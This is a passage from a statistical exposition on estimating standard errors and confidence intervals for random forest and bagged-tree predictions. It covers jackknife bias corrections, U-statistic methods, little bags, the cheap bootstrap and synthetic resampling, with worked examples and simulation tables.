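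Write $\hat v$ for the squared member spread. In a large data set, a single case has little effect on most trees, so its draw count and the tree's prediction are almost independent. The variance of their centred product is then about the variance of the count, which is close to 1, times the variance of the prediction, which is $\hat v$. Since $C_i$ averages B such products, its Monte Carlo variance is about $\hat v/B$. The expected square of a noisy quantity is its true square plus its variance, so over n cases the infinitesimal jackknife is too large by about

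$$\frac{n\hat v}{B}$$

For the jackknife-after-bootstrap, about B/e trees omit case i and the other B(1 − 1/e) include it. The difference between the omitting trees and the whole ensemble is (1 − 1/e) times the difference between the two groups' averages. Its Monte Carlo variance is

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)^2\left(\frac{e\,\hat v}{B}+\frac{\hat v}{B(1-1/e)}\right)=(e-1)\frac{\hat v}{B}$$

so the total bias is e − 1, or about 1.72, times as large as for the infinitesimal jackknife.

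These biases can be much larger than the variance we want to estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 500 trees, the squared member spread is 12, and the true sampling variance is 4. Then $n\hat v/B$ is 24. Even if the infinitesimal jackknife would be exactly right with infinitely many trees, it averages 28 with 500, which gives a standard error of 5.3, or 2.6 times the true value of 2. The jackknife-after-bootstrap averages 45.2, which gives a standard error 3.4 times the true value.

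*Significance-First Splitting* (2026) misinterprets this effect. It describes the infinitesimal jackknife as an estimate of how much the forecast would change under a different random seed, and states that the estimated standard error approaches zero as B grows. Only the bias approaches zero. The three-plot example includes every possible resample, so it has no Monte Carlo error, and the estimate is still 1.65. Efron says explicitly that the standard error refers to the sampling variability of the data. The mistake is understandable, because Monte Carlo error accounts for 24 of the 28 in the example with 500 trees.

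### The corrections and the number of trees

Since $\hat v$ comes from the same trees, we can estimate the bias and subtract it. The corrected estimates of Wager and colleagues are

$$\hat V_{IJ}-\frac{n\hat v}{B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat V_J-(e-1)\frac{n\hat v}{B}$$

Peng and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the variance of the products directly, without assuming that counts and predictions are nearly independent. The two corrections gave very similar results in their simulations, which had 100 cases and used the mean, variance and maximum of a sample instead of trees.

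Subtracting the average error still leaves the random error. For the infinitesimal jackknife, its Monte Carlo variance is approximately

$$\frac{2n\hat v^2}{B^2}+\frac{4V\hat v}{B}$$

if the estimate with infinitely many trees equals $V$. In the example this is 1.15 + 0.38 = 1.54. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard deviation of 1.24 around the true value of 4, or 31%. For the jackknife-after-bootstrap the figure is 50%. The table shows how both problems shrink as the ensemble grows.

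| Trees | Uncorrected standard error ÷ true: infinitesimal jackknife | Same: jackknife-after-bootstrap | Monte Carlo SD of corrected variance: infinitesimal jackknife | Same: jackknife-after-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 31% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 17% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6% | 8% |
| 31,623 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 2% | 3% |

The last row has n^1.5 trees. Wager and colleagues want the Monte Carlo error to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which requires B to grow like n^1.5 for the bias $n\hat v/B$ but only like n for the random error. The corrected estimates therefore need a number of trees proportional to n. They also calculate that the jackknife-after-bootstrap needs about 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same precision.

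These orders describe how B must grow, not how many trees are enough for a particular data set. They also assume the two variances are roughly constant, although $V$ usually falls as data accumulate. For trees grown on subsamples, Peng and colleagues conclude that consistent variance estimation takes far more than n trees. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of trees for the uncorrected estimate, so it doesn't show that the corrected estimate needs as many.

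Efron suggests measuring the Monte Carlo error of the standard error from a single ensemble by dividing the resamples into groups, say 20, recomputing the standard error without each group in turn, and seeing how much the results vary. He tried this on data from 164 men who had taken a cholesterol drug, where each resample produced a polynomial curve instead of a tree. The Monte Carlo error was about 5% with 1,000 resamples and 2% with 4,000, and he considered 1,000 sufficient.

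However, this check does not detect the upward bias. The median ratio of Efron's standard errors to the member spread was 0.91, which makes $\hat v$ about 1.2 times the estimated variance. With 164 cases and 1,000 resamples, the bias is then roughly 20% of the variance, or 10% of the standard error. Regression trees usually have a much larger spread relative to the ensemble's standard error, so the correction matters more for them.

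### Negative variances and what software does with them

The corrected estimate is the difference between two noisy numbers, so it can be negative. A negative estimate is most likely where the forecast is stable but the individual trees disagree. In the example with 1,000 cases and 500 trees, suppose the true variance at some prediction point is 1 instead of 4 and the squared member spread is still 12. If the Monte Carlo errors are roughly normal, the corrected infinitesimal jackknife is negative about 19% of the time and the corrected jackknife-after-bootstrap about 30%.

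Wright's *Ranger prediction*, part of the widely used random forest package ranger, replaces a negative jackknife-after-bootstrap variance estimate with zero. The reported standard error is then exactly 0, and a normal-quantile interval has no width. A user who sees this should grow more trees, because the zero means that the estimate failed, not that the forecast is certain.

For the infinitesimal jackknife, ranger's default, the usual remedy is a calibration step. The version in *The infinitesimal jackknife for random forests* works as follows:

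1. Compute the corrected variance at every point the user wants to predict.
2. Compute it again with a random half of the trees.
3. Use the differences between the two sets to estimate the size of the Monte Carlo noise.
4. Adjust all the variances together by empirical Bayes, a method that uses the distribution of the whole set of estimates to correct each one for noise.

Calibration makes every variance positive, but it can also make a case's standard error depend on which other cases the user predicts at the same time. With 20 or fewer cases, the code skips calibration and issues a warning, so variances can again be negative. R Project's *test jackknife* (2023), a test file for ranger, checks that this warning appears when a user predicts a single case.

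The square root of a negative variance is undefined, so R returns NaN ("not a number"). In one GitHub issue for ranger, a user describes many negative variances that became NaN standard errors. In another, from August 2022, a user asks why both NaN and 0 appear. Predicting more than 20 cases at once avoids the NaNs, but only more trees reduce the underlying noise.

The default settings grow few trees for this purpose. mlr-org's *mlr learners regr.ranger*, which documents ranger for the R machine-learning framework mlr3, lists 500 trees and the infinitesimal jackknife as defaults. For 1,000 cases, this corresponds to the first row of the table above. The learner also offers the member spread and the total variance as "standard errors".

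### The bias that remains with infinitely many trees

Even a complete ensemble gives biased variance estimates when cases interact, that is, when the effect of one case on the forecast depends on which others are present. Trees create many such interactions. In the three-plot example, plot 4 raises the forecast to 8 only if plot 3 is missing.

We can split the sampling variance into a part $V_1$ from the separate effects of single cases, a part $V_2$ from interactions between pairs, a part $V_3$ from interactions among three cases, and so on. Using a result by Efron and Charles Stein from 1981, Wager and colleagues compare

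$$V = V_1+V_2+V_3+\dots$$

$$E[\hat V_J] \approx V_1+2V_2+3V_3+\dots \qquad E[\hat V_{IJ}] \approx V_1$$

The jackknife counts each interaction between two cases twice, because deleting either case removes it. It counts an interaction among three cases three times. The infinitesimal jackknife approximates the effect of each case averaged over all the others, and interactions cancel in that average. Wager and colleagues call this last step heuristic because it replaces the unknown population with the observed data, which may distort the interaction terms.

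An ensemble of fully grown trees with a single predictor is simple enough to check directly. Each tree predicts the outcome of the case nearest the prediction point in its resample. In a large data set, a resample omits the nearest case with probability q = 1/e = 0.368, so the complete ensemble gives that case a weight of 1 − q = 0.63, the second nearest q(1 − q) = 0.23, the third 0.09, and so on. If the conditional mean is flat near the point and the outcomes have independent noise with variance σ², the sampling variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or 0.46σ².

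Now let $D_r$ be the difference between the outcome of the r-th nearest case and the forecast the ensemble would make from the cases further away. Its expected square is (1 + 0.46)σ². Apart from the sign, the jackknife difference for that case is $(1-q)q^{r-1}D_r$ and the covariance with its draw count is $q^r D_r$. Squaring and adding over all cases gives these averages:

| | Average value | Relative to the true variance |
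|---|---|---|
| True sampling variance | 0.46σ² | 1 |
| Jackknife-after-bootstrap | 0.68σ² | 1.46 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 0.23σ² | 0.50 |
| Mean of the two | 0.45σ² | 0.98 |

Even with unlimited data and trees, the infinitesimal jackknife captures only half of this ensemble's sampling variance, so the standard error is about 30% too small. This happens because the forecast depends on very few cases, and their interactions do not shrink as n grows. Larger leaves spread the weight over more cases and should reduce both biases.

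Peng and colleagues found a similar failure for the bagged maximum of a sample from a uniform distribution. They reported that the infinitesimal jackknife estimate is about a quarter of the true variance, but their formulas appear to contain an error. For a sample of two cases, which can be checked by hand, the formulas give a true variance of 0.061 instead of 0.045 and an average estimate of 0.010 instead of 0.021. Redoing the calculation for large n gives an estimate of about half the true variance, as with the fully grown trees. Their general conclusion is still sound that the method works when the bagged estimate is close to a sum of separate contributions from the cases.

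The contrast between the two methods also depends on how the trees are grown. For subsampled trees, Peng and colleagues prove that the infinitesimal jackknife, with its usual correction for subsample size, doubles the pair term and triples the next, so it tends to be too large, like the ordinary jackknife. *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics* (Juergens, 2025) gives conditions under which the ordinary jackknife is consistent for such ensembles: the separate effects of single cases must dominate the variance, no small group of cases may dominate the sum of squared effects, and there must be enough subsamples for every case to appear many times.

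### Simulations and the case for averaging

If one estimate is too large because it doubles the pair interactions and the other is too small because it drops them, their mean gets the pairs right:

$$\frac{E[\hat V_J]+E[\hat V_{IJ}]}{2} \approx V_1+V_2+\tfrac32V_3+\dots$$

Wager and colleagues tested this idea on random forests with four kinds of data. In the first three, the predictors are uniform between 0 and 1:

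- Cosine: the outcome is 3cos(π(X₁ + X₂)), without noise, and there are two predictors.
- XOR: for each of two pairs of predictors, the outcome rises by 5 if exactly one of the pair is above 0.6. There are 50 predictors, and the noise has variance 1.
- AND: the outcome is 10 higher if four particular predictors are all above 0.3. There are 500 predictors, and the noise has variance 1.
- Auto: the outcomes are a forest's predictions of fuel consumption for 314 real cars, plus simulated noise.

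They drew 100 training sets for each design and compared the corrected estimates with the true variance at fixed test points. In the table, IJ is the infinitesimal jackknife, J the jackknife-after-bootstrap and MSE the mean squared error of the variance estimate.

| Design | n | B | Bias: IJ | Bias: J | Bias: mean of both | MSE: IJ | MSE: J | MSE: mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
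| Cosine | 50 | 200 | −0.15 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Cosine | 200 | 500 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| XOR | 50 | 200 | −0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| XOR | 200 | 500 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| AND | 50 | 200 | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 4.64 | 2.09 |
| AND | 200 | 500 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Auto | 314 | 1,000 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

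The biases have the predicted signs in every row. The mean of the two estimates has little bias in the cosine, XOR and Auto designs. It is more biased in the AND design, where the outcome depends on four predictors at once. Wager and colleagues suspect that interactions among three or more training cases are the cause. The table does not include the true variances, so the biases can't be converted into percentages.

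The infinitesimal jackknife has the lowest mean squared error in every row because it varies less from one training set to the next. With 50 cases in the AND design, squared bias contributes only about 0.05 to its mean squared error of 1.21. But these ensembles had only two and a half to four times as many trees as cases. Part of the jackknife-after-bootstrap's extra variability is Monte Carlo error. More trees would remove that error but not the sampling biases, so averaging the two estimates should perform better in larger ensembles than it does here.

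Two further simulations each repeated a single setting many times. In the first, Wager and colleagues bagged five-leaf trees on 500 cases whose conditional mean was a step function with four jumps. The variance of the ensemble rises sharply near each jump. Over 1,000 repetitions with 10,000 trees each, the corrected infinitesimal jackknife estimates had, on average, peaks of the right height in the right places. Each leaf held about 100 cases, which may explain why the method did so much better than in the calculation with fully grown trees. In the second simulation, which had only 25 cases, the jackknife-after-bootstrap estimate was too high, the infinitesimal jackknife estimate was too low, and their mean was almost unbiased.

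The gap also appears in real data, here with stepwise regression rather than a tree as the base learner. For one patient in a study of 97 men with prostate cancer, the estimated variance settled at 0.093 with the jackknife-after-bootstrap and 0.067 with the infinitesimal jackknife. Wager and colleagues recommend the mean of the two, 0.08, as the less biased estimate. The corresponding standard errors are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.28, so the choice of estimate changes the width of an interval by up to 18%.

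There is a good argument for using the mean of the two estimates for intervals when the ensemble is large enough to keep Monte Carlo error small. A variance estimate that is systematically too low reduces coverage at every similar point, and growing more trees does not fix this. With few trees, the infinitesimal jackknife is safer because the noise in the jackknife-after-bootstrap can outweigh the benefit of removing bias. Wager and colleagues used the mean, with 10,000 trees, for the forest fitted to data on 314 cars.

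One of the test cars shows that a standard error can be a poor guide to the error of a single prediction. The forest predicted the fuel consumption of a 1982 Dodge Rampage almost exactly, but with a standard error of about 2 miles per gallon. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a truck, and Wager and colleagues suggest that the forest could not clearly place it in either group. A different training set might have changed the prediction considerably, even though this prediction happened to be accurate.

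Predictions can also have small standard errors and still be biased. Wager and colleagues trained three forests of 40,000 trees on 3,065 e-mails to recognise spam, with 5, 19 or all 57 predictors available at each split. The forest with 5 predictors per split had standard errors below 0.1 for almost all its predictions, but it often gave middling probabilities to e-mails that the forest with 19 classified confidently. They attribute this to bias, which neither jackknife method measures.

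## Standard errors from subsamples and repeated ensembles

Both jackknife methods use trees grown on one training set to estimate how the forecast would change with a different training set. A more direct approach is to imitate new training sets by drawing n cases with replacement from the data, growing a whole new ensemble on them and recording its forecast. After R repeats, the standard deviation of the R forecasts is the bootstrap standard error of the ensemble. Unlike the member spread, it measures how much the averaged forecast varies.

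The difficulty is the amount of computation. Each of the R repeats needs its own B trees, for a total of R × B, so 200 repeats of a 500-tree ensemble take 100,000 trees. RoyChowdhury and Lam add that ordinary bootstrap theory assumes each repeated forecast is exact, so it cannot be used to decide how many trees a repeat needs.

### Many small ensembles

Mentch and Hooker credit Sexton and Laake (2009) with an early proposal for bootstrap standard errors of bagged trees. Sexton and Laake showed that the repeated ensembles can be much smaller than the original. The forecast of an ensemble with only b trees varies too much, but the excess is predictable. Its variance is V + M/b, where V is again the sampling variance and M the variance between trees grown on the same data. The trees inside each small ensemble give an estimate of M, so we can subtract the excess:

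1. Draw a bootstrap sample of n cases.
2. Grow b trees, each on its own resample of that sample, and record the mean and variance of their predictions.
3. Repeat R times.
4. Take the variance of the R means and subtract the average within-ensemble variance divided by b.

If all the errors are normal, the Monte Carlo variance of the result is about

$$\frac{2(V+M/b)^2}{R-1}+\frac{2M^2}{R\,b^2(b-1)}$$

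The table applies this formula to the earlier example, where V was 4 and M was 12. Each row uses 2,000 trees in total.

| Ensembles × trees in each | Average estimate before correction | Monte Carlo SD after correction, relative to V |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 500 | 4.02 | 82% |
| 20 × 100 | 4.12 | 33% |
| 200 × 10 | 5.2 | 13% |
| 500 × 4 | 7 | 11% |
| 1,000 × 2 | 10 | 13% |

Tiny ensembles use the trees much more efficiently than large ones, provided we apply the correction. Without it, the variance estimate from 500 ensembles of four trees would be 75% too high.

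These trees are an extra cost, because they are not quite the trees of the original ensemble. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the cases, but a resample of a bootstrap sample contains only

$$1-e^{-(1-1/e)} \approx 47\%$$

The repeats therefore describe an ensemble whose trees have seen less of the data, and their average would usually make a poorer forecast.

### Little bags

Athey, Tibshirani and Wager avoided the extra trees in generalized random forests, a 2019 extension of the method to other targets such as treatment effects. Their software package, grf, arranges the trees of a single forest in small groups, called little bags:

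1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Grow a few trees, often two, each on its own subsample of that half.
3. Repeat with a new random half for each group.
4. Average all the trees to get the forecast.
5. Take the variance of the group means and subtract the average within-group variance divided by the group size.

Using half the data gives the right scale. The mean of a random half varies around the full sample's mean with variance

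$$\left(1-\frac12\right)\frac{s^2}{n/2}=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

which is the textbook squared standard error of the full mean. With two trees per group, step 5 amounts to computing the covariance between the two members of a pair.

Each tree on its own comes from an ordinary random subsample of all the data, so every tree contributes to the forecast. Grouping adds a little Monte Carlo error because trees in the same group share more data. In the example, the forecast's Monte Carlo variance would be 0.008 with 1,000 pairs and 0.006 with 2,000 ungrouped trees. Both are tiny compared with a sampling variance of 4.

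The main advantage over the jackknife methods is that the noise in the variance estimate does not grow with the number of cases. With the same variances and 500 trees in 250 pairs, the Monte Carlo standard deviation is about 20% of V for any number of cases. For the corrected infinitesimal jackknife, the earlier formula gives 31% with 1,000 cases and 86% with 10,000.

However, the group means vary only because each group uses a different random half of the data, and that variation is part of the spread among members. Apart from noise, the estimate therefore has the same upper limit as the infinitesimal jackknife and is too low where the trees are highly correlated. The method also cannot be used with standard bootstrap forests, because each tree's subsample must fit inside half the data. O'Connell left the grf estimator out of his comparisons for this reason.

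### Subsampled trees as a U-statistic

Mentch and Hooker took a different approach, based on a class of averages that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Let h(S) be the prediction, at a fixed point, of a tree grown on a subsample S of k cases. The average over all possible subsamples,

$$U=\binom{n}{k}^{-1}\sum_{S}h(S)$$

is a U-statistic, and h is its kernel.

With the six fertiliser plots and k = 2, there are 15 subsamples. A tree grown on two plots cuts halfway between them, so at dose 3.4 it predicts the yield of whichever plot is nearer. Plot 3 is the nearest of all and decides five of the 15 forecasts. Plot 4 decides four, plot 2 three, plot 5 two and plot 1 one. The average is

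$$\frac{5\cdot4+4\cdot8+3\cdot3+2\cdot9+1\cdot2}{15}=5.4$$

Real data have far too many subsamples to use them all. An ensemble of B trees on randomly chosen subsamples is an *incomplete* U-statistic. Mentch and Hooker proved that its forecast is approximately normal in large data sets, even with the random choice of predictors in a random forest, if k grows more slowly than √n. The variance is approximately

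$$\frac{k^2}{n}\zeta_1+\frac{1}{B}\zeta_k$$

Here ζ₁ is the covariance between two trees whose training sets share exactly one case, and ζₖ is the variance of a single tree. Two random subsamples share k²/n cases on average. If every shared case adds ζ₁ to the covariance, the average covariance between trees is k²ζ₁/n. That term estimates the sampling variance, and ζₖ/B accounts for the variance from using only B trees.

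To estimate both components, Mentch and Hooker change how the subsamples are chosen:

1. Pick one training case.
2. Draw many subsamples of k cases that all include it, grow a tree on each and average the predictions.
3. Repeat with other cases.
4. Use the variance of these averages to estimate ζ₁ and the variance of all the individual predictions to estimate ζₖ.

In their coverage experiments, they picked 50 cases and grew 250 trees for each, for a total of 12,500 trees. The user can use these trees as the ensemble itself (the "internal" version) or grow them in addition to an ordinary ensemble (the "external" version). The internal version needs no further trees, but only because the ensemble is already large.

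Mentch and Hooker experimented with two regression functions, a straight line with one predictor and a curved function of five predictors with an interaction. For each setting, they simulated 250 training sets and built a 95% interval at the centre of the predictor space. In the external version, the ensemble had as many trees as there were cases.

| Function | n | k | Coverage, external | Coverage, internal |
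|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 200 | 30 | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Straight line | 1,000 | 60 | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| Curved, five predictors | 500 | 50 | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Curved, five predictors | 1,000 | 75 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The target is the expected ensemble prediction, approximated by the average of 1,000 ensembles. In the first row, 228 of the 250 intervals (91.2%) contained it. If the true coverage were 95%, the observed coverage over 250 repetitions would usually be within about 2.7 percentage points of 95%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either the low or the high values.

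Mentch and Hooker attribute the high coverage to using too few cases and trees to estimate ζ₁, and the size of the resulting error supports this. An average over 250 trees has Monte Carlo variance of about ζₖ/250, which inflates the estimate of ζ₁. Since ζ₁ is at most ζₖ/k, the relative error is at least about k/250, which is 12% for k = 30 and 30% for k = 75. The error is larger when single cases have little separate effect. If the intervals were otherwise exact, coverage of 99.6% would mean that the estimated variance was about twice the true variance.

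Growing more trees for each chosen case reduces this error but takes a lot of computation. Mentch and Hooker used about 400,000 reports of bird sightings to predict how often observers would see an Indigo Bunting in each month. They grew 5,000 trees on subsamples of 650 for the predictions. For the external estimate of ζ₁, they picked 250 cases and grew 5,000 trees for each, a total of 1.25 million. Each tree is quick to grow because the subsamples are small, which is part of the method's appeal.

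### Larger subsamples

The formula k²ζ₁/n assumes that two trees with ten cases in common have ten times the covariance of trees with one. In practice they have at least that much, because trees also respond to combinations of cases. The exact sampling variance of the complete ensemble is

$$V=\sum_{d=1}^{k}p_d\,\zeta_d$$

where p_d is the probability that two random subsamples share d cases and ζ_d is the covariance between their trees. With 100 cases and subsamples of ten, two subsamples share no case 33% of the time, one case 41% of the time and two cases 20% of the time. With subsamples of 50, they share about 25 cases and almost never just one. An estimate based on ζ₁ then relies on a situation that hardly occurs in the ensemble.

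Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, point out that this bias remains even if one could use every possible subsample. It also affects a less computationally demanding estimator that Zhou, Mentch and Hooker published in 2021 and connected to the infinitesimal jackknife.

Fully grown trees with a single predictor again show the size of the problem. Each tree predicts the outcome of the nearest case in its subsample. Suppose the conditional mean is flat, the noise has variance σ², and both n and k are large. Two trees with one case in common covary only if that case is the nearest of all 2k − 1, so ζ₁ = σ²/(2k − 1). The formula then gives about fσ²/2, where f = k/n, while the true sampling variance is fσ²/(2 − f). The estimate is too low by a fraction f/2, which is 5% when each tree uses a tenth of the data and 25% when it uses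 half. The underestimate would be larger for trees that depend more heavily on combinations of cases.

Xu and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting M from the variance v of a single tree:

$$V=v-M$$

The squared member spread estimates M. The variance v is harder, because overlapping trees from the same data set are too similar to each other. But two trees with no case in common are independent, so half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of v. The method makes sure there are enough such trees:

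1. Shuffle the cases and cut them into as many separate subsamples of size k as fit.
2. Grow one tree on each and compute the variance of their predictions.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, and average these variances to estimate v.
4. Subtract the variance of all the trees' predictions, multiplied by (B − 1)/B.

Every tree also contributes to the forecast, so estimating the standard error needs no extra trees. Step 1 needs at least two non-overlapping subsamples, which limits the subsample size k to n/2, although Xu and colleagues propose an extension to larger subsamples.

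In the fertiliser example with k = 2, one shuffle might pair plot 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. The trees grown on these pairs predict 3, 4 and 9, which have a variance of 10.33. There are 15 ways to pair the six plots, and the average variance over all of them is 7.36. The variance of the 15 distinct tree forecasts is 6.11, so the estimated sampling variance is 7.36 − 6.11 = 1.25. The forecast is 5.4 with a standard error of 1.1.

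The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so noise in either one can swamp it. If the correlation between trees is 0.05, the variance of a single tree, v, is 20 times the variance of the ensemble, V, and a 5% error in v is as large as V itself. The estimate can even be negative, and Xu and colleagues smooth it across nearby prediction points to make negative values less common. Adding trees doesn't solve the problem entirely, because when each tree uses half the data, at most two trees at a time can be independent, however often we reshuffle the data set.

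Xu and colleagues report that their estimators had lower bias than earlier ones in simulations and reached the intended coverage. Their proof that the ratio of the estimate to the true variance approaches one covers only complete ensembles with k growing more slowly than √n. For subsamples near n/2, the theory therefore guarantees that the estimate is unbiased, but not that it is close to the true variance in any one data set.

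### A few repeated ensembles and a Student t quantile

All these methods try to estimate the standard error accurately. In October 2026, RoyChowdhury and Lam proposed accepting a rough estimate and widening the interval to allow for it. They adapted the "cheap bootstrap", a method Henry Lam had introduced in 2022, to bagged ensembles:

1. Grow the ensemble on the original data and record its forecast $\hat\theta$.
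2. Draw a bootstrap sample of n cases, grow a second ensemble of B trees on it with the same settings, and record its forecast $\hat\theta^*_1$.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are R such forecasts. One is enough.
4. Compute the scale

$$S=\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\hat\theta^*_r-\hat\theta)^2}$$

5. Report $\hat\theta \pm t_R\,S$, where $t_R$ is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with R degrees of freedom.

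The total cost is (R + 1)B trees.

The t quantile works because, in large data sets, the original forecast's error and the R differences in step 4 behave like independent normal variables with the same standard deviation. Dividing the error by S cancels that unknown standard deviation, and the ratio has a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the number of repeats, not the number of cases. The quantile is 12.7 with one repeat and 2.57 with five. Using the normal quantile, 1.96, would reduce coverage to 70% with one repeat and 89% with five.

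A small R therefore costs width instead of coverage. The table shows how much, for ensembles of 500 trees, if the approximation is exact.

| Repeats | Total trees | t quantile | Average width relative to an interval with known standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12.71 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 4.30 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 2.57 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 10,500 | 2.09 | 1.05 |

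Five repeats seem to be a sensible minimum. With five, the intervals are on average 25% wider than the ideal, and the computation is six times that of the forecast alone.

RoyChowdhury and Lam prove that coverage approaches 95% for trees grown on subsamples of k cases, under several conditions. The subsample size k must grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is about 8 for 4,000 cases, although a growth rate does not set a limit for any particular n. The number of trees must grow at least slightly faster than n/k. Outcomes must be bounded, and the leaf that contains the prediction point must always hold at least a fixed share of the subsample, which excludes fully grown trees.

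The hardest condition to accept is that replacing c training cases changes that leaf's membership by at most c cases. Ordinary trees don't satisfy it. In the fertiliser example, raising the yield of plot 3 from 4 to 8 moved the cut from 3.5 to 2.5. The leaf for dose 3.4 changed from plots 1, 2 and 3 to plots 3, 4, 5 and 6, so changing one case moved five others into or out of the leaf. The theorem covers an idealised tree, so support for using the method on real forests comes mainly from simulation.

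In the forest simulation, five predictors were uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome followed one full sine wave over the range of the first predictor, rose with the square of the second and with half the value of the third, and fell by the value of the fourth. The fifth had no effect. The noise was normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trees had at most four levels of cuts. RoyChowdhury and Lam used up to 4,000 cases, varied the number of trees from 1% to 110% of the number of cases, and simulated each setting 480 times. Coverage at the centre of the predictor space approached 95% as the number of cases grew, even with a single repeat. The intervals became much shorter over the first few repeats and changed little after about five. Drawing the trees' training cases with or without replacement made little difference.

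With very few trees, the intervals were too wide and coverage was above 95%, because each difference in step 4 contains the Monte Carlo error of two ensembles. The variance of a difference is therefore about V + 2M/B, while the forecast's variance is V + M/B. RoyChowdhury and Lam suggest using about three quarters of n trees per ensemble. For 4,000 cases, this is 3,000 trees per ensemble, or 18,000 for the original ensemble and five repeats.

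The results are encouraging, but they come from one regression function, one prediction point and shallow trees. The intervals also target the expected ensemble prediction, which RoyChowdhury and Lam approximated with 320,000 trees. The simulation did not measure how often the intervals contained the true conditional mean, which is 0 at the test point.

### Paired forests on simulated outcomes

O'Connell estimates his covariance floor, the variance that more trees can't remove, by simulating new outcomes for the existing predictor values. His February 2026 method, procedure-aligned synthetic resampling, has five steps:

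1. Estimate the conditional mean and the noise variance at each training case.
2. Simulate a new set of n outcomes by adding normal noise to the estimated means.
3. Grow two forests on the simulated data, with the same settings but independent random choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times.
5. At each prediction point, compute the covariance between the paired forests' forecasts across the R data sets.

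Both forests in a pair are trained on the same simulated outcomes, but their Monte Carlo errors are independent and do not add to the covariance on average. The estimate therefore needs no correction for the number of trees, just as with pairs of trees in little bags. More trees only make it less noisy. The method requires 2RB trees plus those for step 1. O'Connell used 150 simulated data sets in his experiments, and therefore 300 forests, for each real data set.

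The accuracy depends on step 1. Simply squaring the residuals from a forest would mix the outcome noise with the forest's own errors. O'Connell instead obtains two predictions, m₁ and m₂, for each case from forests that did not train on it, using separate random splits of the data, and multiplies the two residuals:

$$s_i=(Y_i-m_1)(Y_i-m_2)$$

If the random errors of m₁ and m₂ are independent, they cancel on average, leaving the noise variance plus the square of the two predictions' shared bias. The estimate is therefore too high wherever the forests are biased. A further forest smooths these products to estimate the noise variance for each case.

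O'Connell concludes that the estimated floor for continuous outcomes must also err upwards. This depends on the assumption that more noise never lowers the floor, and it leaves aside the effect of simulating from an imperfect conditional mean. The two predictions are also not fully independent, because both come from the same data set. Any positive correlation between their errors would raise the noise estimate further.

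He tested the method in 36 scenarios, which combined 200 or 400 cases, 10 or 30 predictors, three numbers of candidate predictors per split and three ways of drawing each tree's data. To find the true floor, he simulated 300 sets of outcomes per scenario and grew a forest of 8,000 trees on each. For continuous outcomes, the average estimate was 29% to 52% above the average true floor in all 36 scenarios. This is an excess of roughly 14% to 23% for the standard error. In a harder test with 200 cases and 200 predictors, most of them irrelevant, the excess was 74%.

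The estimates were worse at showing *where* the forecast is uncertain. With 400 cases and 10 predictors, their correlation with the true floor across prediction points was between 0.79 and 0.89. With 200 cases and 30 predictors it was between 0.20 and 0.47, and in the test with 200 predictors it was 0.13. These figures use estimates averaged over 50 data sets, but a user has only one data set. In one scenario with 400 cases and 10 predictors, the standard deviation of a single estimate was typically about 40% of the estimate's value.

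O'Connell then built 95% prediction intervals for new outcomes by combining the floor, the Monte Carlo variance and the estimated noise variance. He repeated this with 200 training sets in two scenarios, with 400 prediction points each.

| Scenario | Synthetic resampling | Infinitesimal jackknife with the same noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 cases, 10 predictors | 94.2% | 89.8% |
| 200 cases, 30 predictors | 94.5% | 89.9% |

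Coverage close to 95% is a good result but a weak test of the floor estimate, because most of the width of these intervals comes from noise. In the scenario with 400 cases, the estimated noise variance averaged about 1.25, the estimated floor 0.37 and the true floor 0.29. At these average values, replacing the estimated floor with the true one would narrow the interval by less than 3%.

O'Connell attributes the lower coverage of the jackknife intervals to the covariance floor, which he believes the infinitesimal jackknife does not capture. But he also proves that the floor is the variance of the infinite forest's forecast across new sets of outcomes, which is part of the sampling variance the infinitesimal jackknife is designed to estimate. More likely, the jackknife estimates were too low, as they were for fully grown trees in the earlier calculation.

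He also ran the same two scenarios with outcomes of 0 or 1, where the forest predicts a probability. Those intervals are for the probability and include no outcome noise, so they test the standard error more directly. Coverage averaged 94.9% and 95.0%, compared with 78.3% and 79.1% for the infinitesimal jackknife. Coverage again varied between points and was too low where the true floor was small and too high where it was large.

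## From standard error to 95% interval: normality, bias and error in the standard error

Suppose an ensemble forecasts a yield of 9 tonnes and one of these methods gives a standard error of 0.5. The usual 95% interval is 9 ± 0.98. The argument that such intervals contain the conditional mean 95% of the time has three premises:

1. Over repeated training sets, the forecast is approximately normal.
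2. Its average over those training sets is the conditional mean.
3. The estimated standard error equals the true one.

Let $m$ be the conditional mean, $\bar\theta$ the expected ensemble prediction and $b=\bar\theta-m$ the bias. With enough trees to ignore Monte Carlo error, the forecast's error in units of the estimated standard error is

$$\frac{\hat\theta-m}{\sqrt{\hat V}}=\sqrt{\frac{V}{\hat V}}\left(\frac{\hat\theta-\bar\theta}{\sqrt V}+\frac{b}{\sqrt V}\right)$$

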